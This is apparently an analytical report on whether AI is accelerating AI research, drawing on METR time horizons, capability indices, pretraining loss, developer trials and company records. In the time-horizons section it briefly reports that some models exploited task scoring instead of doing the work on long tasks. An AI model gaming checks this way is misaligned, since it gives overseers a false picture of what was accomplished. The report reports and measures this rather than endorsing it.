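Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, AI developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and the same goes for correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Estimates of *r* already include this growing difficulty, so an estimate above 1 means that gains from research have so far outpaced it, and subtracting it again would count it twice. But *r* is an average over past years, and it would fall if software approached a fundamental limit. Progress would then accelerate for a while and flatten out.

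The time needed for training runs also limits how fast software can improve. If each doubling of software quality needed its own three-month run, progress for *r* = 1.2 would fall behind the formula after the seventh doubling. Software would be 128 times as good by then and could still improve 16-fold a year. For *r* = 2, progress would fall behind after the third doubling. Developers could reduce the delay by using efficiency gains to shorten runs instead of training larger models, or by improving a finished model with further training and better tools. Training time is therefore a stronger argument against the last, near-vertical part of the curve than against a sharp rise.

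### The analogy with mathematics

Pachocki thinks the loop could speed up suddenly before AI automates the whole research process. In OpenAI's November post, he wrote that people who focus on full automation overlook a possible step change from AI's work on one part of the research, the algorithms for pretraining. After the breakthroughs in mathematics, he considers a similarly sudden transformation plausible in deep learning, and wrote that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession "as soon as 2027".

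Pachocki notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, which is one reason to take the analogy seriously. If many such insights remain, a system that can search through ideas as thoroughly as the 2026 models searched for proofs might quickly find a lot of them. Pretraining research also has a clear measure of success, which is whether a new method lowers the loss.

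But checking that score takes much more compute than checking a proof. Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experimentation than mathematics does. A small experiment can also mislead if a method's benefit depends on scale, as most of the measured gains between 2012 and 2023 did. The analogy is therefore strongest for improvements that already show up in small runs. A study that ends in 2029 would be too late for an avalanche in 2027, so Pachocki's scenario is a reason to prefer quicker projects to the foundation's.

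### Ord's doubts about an explosion

Toby Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably will not cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He explained why in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026). In the older picture he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single program rewrites its own code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Today's self-improvement loop involves thousands of people and AI systems, with AI taking over coding and simple experiments first.

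However, coding may not be what limits progress. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new designs. Ord said that AI had not yet demonstrated these abilities. He thinks much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small improvements, which current models may manage, or from rare ideas such as connectionism (building intelligence from networks of simple units). He also pointed out that the recent leaps came in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt a problem repeatedly and check its answer. Learning to run a café in the same way would require running 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

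Ord spoke before the autumn's mathematical results, which weaken any doubt about whether AI can find original arguments. But OpenAI chose the problems, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI can decide what is worth studying. Pretraining research falls between mathematics and the café, because its results are measurable but each measurement uses computing power.

Even if AI could replace every human research skill, Ord thinks progress might level off because of rising complexity or fundamental limits. This is an objection to a self-sustaining explosion, but the case for early safety research doesn't depend on one. Ord also warns that a temporary speed-up could squeeze five years of progress into one, and that society might then miss the smaller failures from which it usually learns. A three-year study that started when the speed-up did would finish two years after it ended.

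### Speed limits outside the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for slowness in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight Columbia essay. They separate progress in AI methods from the development and adoption of useful products. They write that sudden improvements in methods are "certainly possible", but that the economic effects also depend on development and adoption, which are slower. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and work around it.

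Narayanan and Kapoor also think the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. The program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely test unreliable cars on the road at scale. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires trials on people, and societies will not let AI developers expand these trials at will.

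The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that self-driving cars have taken a long time to develop because current AI learns inefficiently from data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and the group sees no reason why future AI could not learn at least as efficiently. This is a fair reply about driving, although teenagers start with many years' experience of the physical world. It is less convincing about clinical trials, because a more efficient learner could learn more from each patient's results but would still have to wait for the patients to recover or fall ill.

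The two sides also disagree about whose adoption of AI matters. Narayanan and Kapoor draw many of their examples from hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions. The AI Futures Project expects the pace of progress to depend on the boldest users, especially AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own latest models. If so, slow adoption elsewhere would not slow the feedback loop in AI research.

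Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project disagree less about AI research than their reputations suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a flood of papers means faster progress, since researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more. They think AI will probably take a gradually larger part in AI development, without any single moment at which recursive self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project accepts that crowding is a risk and agrees that the change will be gradual. Its own model has no discontinuities, but the group compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous and still too steep to ski down.

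Slow adoption would mainly help the foundation's research on AI in hospitals, courts and similar workplaces, where a study might finish before the strongest systems arrived. It would help much less with the risks inside AI companies, whose employees use new models first.

### A continuous rise can still be steep

Christiano's point that slightly worse versions come first also applies to AI that does AI research. Before any system can do all of this research, others should be able to do a quarter of it, then half, then most, so the feedback loop would strengthen gradually.

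If every research task is indispensable, automating 50% of tasks can at most double the original pace of research, automating 75% can at most quadruple it, and automating 99% can at most multiply it by a hundred. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last tasks, so a steady rise in the automated share can produce a hockey stick.

Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners should revise any assumption of a long timeline once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated, but they may be reluctant to share the figures with competitors and regulators.

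Such an alarm would probably still be too late for a three-year study. Suppose AI has just automated half the work and the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023. If each doubling automates 60% of what remains, as Tadepalli estimates, the automated share goes from 50% to 80%, 92% and then nearly 97%. The limit on the speed of research would rise from twice the original pace to 31 times in about 13 months. A shortage of computing power, for instance, could keep actual research much slower than this limit, but the foundation would have to count on such a constraint to finish its study in time.

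## Whether measured capability has accelerated

If AI is already speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. Researchers check this mainly with time horizons, indices that combine many benchmarks, and pretraining loss. Progress on all three has accelerated at some point since 2023, but at different times and probably for different reasons.

### Time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

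*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the current version of the test uses over a hundred software tasks.

The curve of success rate against task length is very flat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope *b* of about 0.58, so the model would complete roughly 40% of tasks twice as long as its 50% time horizon and 17% of tasks sixteen times as long. Raising its success rate on the tasks twice as long by only ten percentage points would therefore double the time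 horizon, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate substantially.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for a series of models. The last column follows from the dates and lengths:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
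| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

On these figures the doubling time halved in three years. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5 hours, the time horizon took eight months to double after GPT-5, which is slower than before, whereas 66 hours would mean it doubled every six weeks. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

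A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than a comparison between any two. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year, or fivefold at the slow end of the interval. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the same data to October 2024. Time horizons have therefore almost certainly grown faster since about 2024 than they did before, but this is little evidence of whether growth sped up again in 2026.

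METR's test is now largely too easy to show whether measured capability has accelerated. METR has no time horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about sixteen hours, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this is true only at 50% success, and that the same tasks are still hard enough to measure progress at 80% or 95%. He is right that a stricter standard would keep the test useful for longer, and it would also help with the problem that some successes on long tasks are not real. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs counted as successes to be illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead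 of doing the work.

The tasks are also unusually well defined, self-contained and easy to grade. People at work, as Lee points out, often depend on colleagues, have to find out what needs doing, and disagree about whether the result is any good. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises both the realism of the tasks and the original suite's reliance on a single collection, HCAST, which supplied 97 of its 170 tasks. Another 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, and only seven were research problems of eight hours or more. METR itself has found, according to a summary in its *Notes*, that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

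This objection is stronger against the level of the curve than against its slope. If a model's time horizon on messy work were always a tenth of METR's figure, it would double just as often and reach any given length about 14 months later, a useful delay for the foundation. The slope is in doubt only if the gap between tidy and messy work is widening, which could happen if developers train their models mainly on tasks that a computer can grade. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is widening, because task lengths on real work inside OpenAI grew more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

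### Capability indices

An index depends less on any one set of tasks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the index that Epoch AI publishes, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical method that can put pupils who sat different exams on one scale. In its basic form, the method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and models one, two and three units better score 73%, 88% and 95%. A gain from 88% to 95% therefore counts for as much as a gain from 50% to 73%. Since the method estimates *C* from whatever benchmarks a model has taken, it can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits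 both.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI compared four measures, and one of them did not speed up. It came from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, part of the 2024 acceleration was limited to the abilities that developers trained for.

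METR has since looked for a further acceleration inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR's public report centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

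METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only statistical noise. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

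Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

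METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. On the simplest reading, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI's help accounted for 0.72 of that 0.9 increase, so without that help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

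The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR on the most important point, the cause of the speed-up. Full publication might not have settled the cause either, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

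Outsiders also learned some things late for reasons other than the redactions. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which could have meant 1.2 or 1.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If they had, the foundation would have heard about it almost four months later.

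### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may simply have caught up, getting the same speed-up from reasoning models that OpenAI got a year earlier. In a reply to METR's findings, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, whose slope on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, which can be seen from ordinary ECI scores alone. Nostalgebraist argues that if AI assistance had added a second speed-up, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's slope has doubled only once.

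This account would explain METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, because the earlier industry-wide trend already includes OpenAI's speed-up. METR suggests the gap could instead arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to public benchmarks than other companies' models. The dates are also a problem for the catching-up account, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the bend. The account works only if Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning considerably later than it released the first product that used reinforcement learning. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

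Revenue is a parallel case of how a combined trend can mislead. Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. This would have happened even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

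Some of Anthropic's gain may also be a one-time jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the rise in ECI with Mythos Preview. Leaked information suggests that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic reached the higher score by spending an unusually large amount on one model, later models may return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on its own index.

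dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* to see how much the trend lines matter. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data points quite well. That is below METR's figure of 1.9, and some of the data points supporting either figure may not be independent. Two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones, so dprkay infers that each pair comes from the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks' progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

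Progress can also speed up because a company puts more into research. In the growth model with a fixed return on research, the rate of progress is proportional to the growth rate of research effort. If Anthropic's effort had been growing 1.5-fold a year and then grew 2.25-fold, progress would be twice as fast with no change in the productivity of each unit of effort. METR's finding on training compute rules out only one such input, leaving others such as additional researchers and computing power for experiments. The cause of the speedup matters for the forecast because a company cannot keep raising the growth rate of its staff and budget for long, whereas a feedback loop might continue.

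These explanations are compatible, and AI assistance probably contributed something. The claim that it contributed most of the acceleration relies on METR's judgement of evidence that few people have seen. The AECI data alone support an acceleration by a factor of between 1.4 and 2 since late 2025, but they don't establish the cause. Infobae reports that METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration, and that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers.

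### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it can show whether the earlier stage of training has improved too. Text reaches a model in fragments called tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives probability *p*₁ to the first correct token, *p*₂ to the second and so on, its log-perplexity over *n* tokens is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

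OpenAI's November post gives the log-perplexity of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, all measured on the same code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the data as evidence against the suspicion that pretraining had reached its limits.

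The two slopes differ so much that the answer to the foundation's question depends on which one holds. At the recent pace, OpenAI would move from 0.76, the value for its mathematical results, to Pachocki's next threshold of 0.68 to 0.70 in five to six months. At the pace before 2026, this would take roughly three years, about as long as the foundation's study.

A faster fall is also surprising in theory. Researchers usually describe loss by a scaling law such as

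*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*C*^*α*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *L*₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and *A* and *α* are constants. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by less each year. To fall by more, it needs either a burst of additional computing power or better methods. The floor also makes it hard to say how much a given drop is worth. From GPT-4 at 0.91 to the model at 0.76, OpenAI removed 29% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.4, and 48% if it is 0.6. Nobody knows where the floor is, and OpenAI expects that smaller drops will bring larger gains in ability as models approach it.

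### Stored-up research or a change of pace

Much of the contrast comes from how flat the earlier years were. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The main exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, whose loss was about as good as that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI therefore knew how to reach that loss a year before its regular models did. A line tracking the best result so far, instead of every release, would probably bend less sharply.

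gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the flat years and the fall together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers went on improving their methods and the company went on acquiring chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described "Spud", a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with pretraining, it could apply the accumulated improvements and use its spare computing power to scale up in a few steps, some of which may have overlapped. Outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have discussed it.

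A simple average supports gw. Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model, which was solving open problems by September 2026. The average of 0.043 a year is about twice the slow pace and less than a third of the fast one. If OpenAI had made the same progress evenly, nobody would have noticed an acceleration. At this average pace, OpenAI would reach 0.68 to 0.70 in about a year and a half to two years.

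OpenAI gives most of the credit to long-term research and computing power, which is close to gw's account, but the two differ on what to expect next. On gw's account, the fall should slow once OpenAI uses up its backlog. AI helped to design OpenAI's recent models, and if that help accounts for a growing part of their improvement, the fall could continue or steepen. The data from 2026 cover too few months to show which is happening.

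Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Another possible source of distortion is that OpenAI changed the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions per page, so an equally good model gets a worse score per token. If the new tokeniser used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide 0.05 of improvement in the slow period, and the true ratio between the two slopes would be nearer four than seven. But a change in 2024 could not have produced the fall after February 2026.

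Microsoft has provided a partial check by testing its own MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code with the same tokeniser. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that the low scores of 2026 come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's training data, but a single result from one date can't confirm the timing.

On 4 December Anthropic followed with its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows it beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit on development. The heights of the two curves are not comparable because developers use different test texts and training data. Readers also cannot tell from the curves whether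 loss fell because of better methods or larger training runs unless the companies disclose how much computing power they used for each model.

Even a perfect loss curve would miss a lot of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from something other than pretraining. The result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models, but it fits what happened at OpenAI in 2024, when its ECI scores accelerated while its loss barely changed.

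### Which shape fits so far

Steady growth at the pace of the early 2020s fits the data poorly, because time horizons and ECI both grew faster after 2024, and noise in individual models cannot explain the increase. The data look most like a change of slope with one or two steps. OpenAI's slope changed with reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic's changed in late 2025, possibly with a step at Mythos Preview. If the fall in OpenAI's loss came from a backlog, it could be another step, spread over several months.

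Nobody has yet shown that growth is hyperbolic, and two slopes per company are too few to tell. METR believes that AI's share of the acceleration is growing, which is a reason to expect hyperbolic growth, but one more year of data would be better evidence. AECI would rise by 29 points in the next twelve months at the present rate, or by 42 if the rate doubled smoothly over that time. After six months, the two paths would be less than three points apart, which is little more than the gap between two versions of the same pretrained model. The foundation would probably have to wait until the second half of 2027 to tell them apart, and much of its two-year delay would have passed by then.

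Records that the companies already hold could shorten that wait. OpenAI also uses AI in its research, so if AI assistance is the main cause, its capability scores, including those of its unreleased models, should show a second bend. If Anthropic was catching up, OpenAI's scores should show no such bend, and Anthropic's new slope should stay constant. Figures for the computing power behind each model, with loss per byte of text instead of per token, would show how much of the fall in 2026 came from larger training runs. Yearly figures for research staff and experiments would show how much came from increases in those inputs. To extend its time horizons, METR would need a new set of long, untidy tasks, which still has to be built. Someone would also have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each task to find out how long it takes.

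## How much AI speeds up real research work

A model can score well on benchmarks without making research faster, for instance if checking its output uses up the time it saves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks, the main source of data so far, may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. Trials, surveys and the companies' internal records measure the work more directly.

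### METR's trials with programmers

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 open-source developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Dubach (2026) notes that tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

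The 19% figure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speed-ups of about 1.2 times and 1.04 times, and both intervals include zero effect.

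METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

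Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, METR would find no speed-up.

Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, so the time they recorded for a task no longer measured their effort. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. A speedup is plausible, but the trial gives almost no information about its size.

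### Speed and value

The 1.9 in that example could also be too high. Perhaps the tenth task was worth only three hours of the developer's time, so nobody would have done it by hand. Without AI, the developer would have spent the 20 hours on ten ordinary tasks. With AI, the developer spends the same 20 hours on nine ordinary tasks and the one worth three hours, which adds up to 21 hours' worth of results. The developer is 1.9 times as fast on the list of tasks but produces only 5% more value.

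METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. On one version of the value question, the median estimate was 2 times for March 2026, 1.3 times for March 2025 in retrospect, and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

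Value is closer to what matters for a feedback loop, but it is harder to judge. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

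If people still misjudged their time by the same proportion as in 2025, a reported threefold speed-up would really be about twofold. The error may have changed since then, so this only indicates how far off such answers could be.

Anthropic has polled its own staff, usually in small numbers. METR counts fewer than 20 respondents in the surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 in a Slack poll for Mythos Preview. In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR replied that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion on other grounds. The same weaknesses would apply to a staff poll that reported an enormous speed-up.

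METR recommends asking managers and productivity researchers instead of individual staff, and asking about value. Managers may be better able to notice when a team produces much more code but no more results.

### From one task to a whole company

Even a correct estimate of an individual's gain can mislead if it covers only part of the work. Suppose AI makes a company's staff 12 times as fast at half of their research work and doesn't help with the rest. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 50 days for the unchanged half and 50/12, or about 4, for the other:

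100/(50 + 50/12) ≈ 1.8.

If AI makes a company's staff 12 times as fast at tasks that used to take half their time, and no faster at the rest, the company's research runs 1.8 times as fast, though the staff could truthfully say that AI makes them 12 times as fast at much of their work. Because of the Baumol effect, further gains on the first half could never raise the overall speedup above 2, but doubling the speed of the other half would raise it to 3.4.

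Dubach estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If AI made coding 12 times as fast but helped with nothing else, the whole process would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

### Records from inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use AI agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation, up from less than one before June.

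The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Agents did seem to remove one bottleneck, since researchers posted fewer requests for help in a main technical support channel and one team stopped holding its advice sessions. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

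The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

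OpenAI's measurements also have a selection problem, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. They may learn to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same, or they may trust better models with harder tasks, which would lower it. OpenAI warns that changes in what its staff delegate could explain part of the improvement.

The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports median answers of 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with those agents is as productive as the whole team without them, the agents multiply its labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This is within the range of value gains in METR's survey, though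 it too depends on people's guesses about a situation they have not experienced.

When OpenAI asked who had the main ideas behind its two latest models, staff in safety and post-training (the refinement of a model after pretraining) said people came up with all of them. But some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights. So Ord's doubt that AI can supply research ideas still fits most of OpenAI's work, but it is starting to look outdated for pretraining.

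### Records from inside Google

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. But Google DeepMind's safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, from idea to finished model. It says some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), that assessment comes from a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. They are close to the kind of people METR recommends asking, but 12 is a very small sample. The accompanying figures show how much a single statistic can exaggerate automation. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but staff fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to an agent in September,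 up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to edit about 88% of the changes.

### How long a task AI can do reliably

The writer Ramez Naam used these records to compare benchmarks with real work. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark scores would imply the same success rate on tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long at Google (roughly six hours). Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do on its own inside the companies that build it.

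The figure for OpenAI includes an upward adjustment, because some failures come from ambiguous or impossible requests or from faulty tools. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check without any such adjustment. Take the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. In October, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for the shorter group and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for the longer one. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these two points, and to the two for March, gives the following:

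| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

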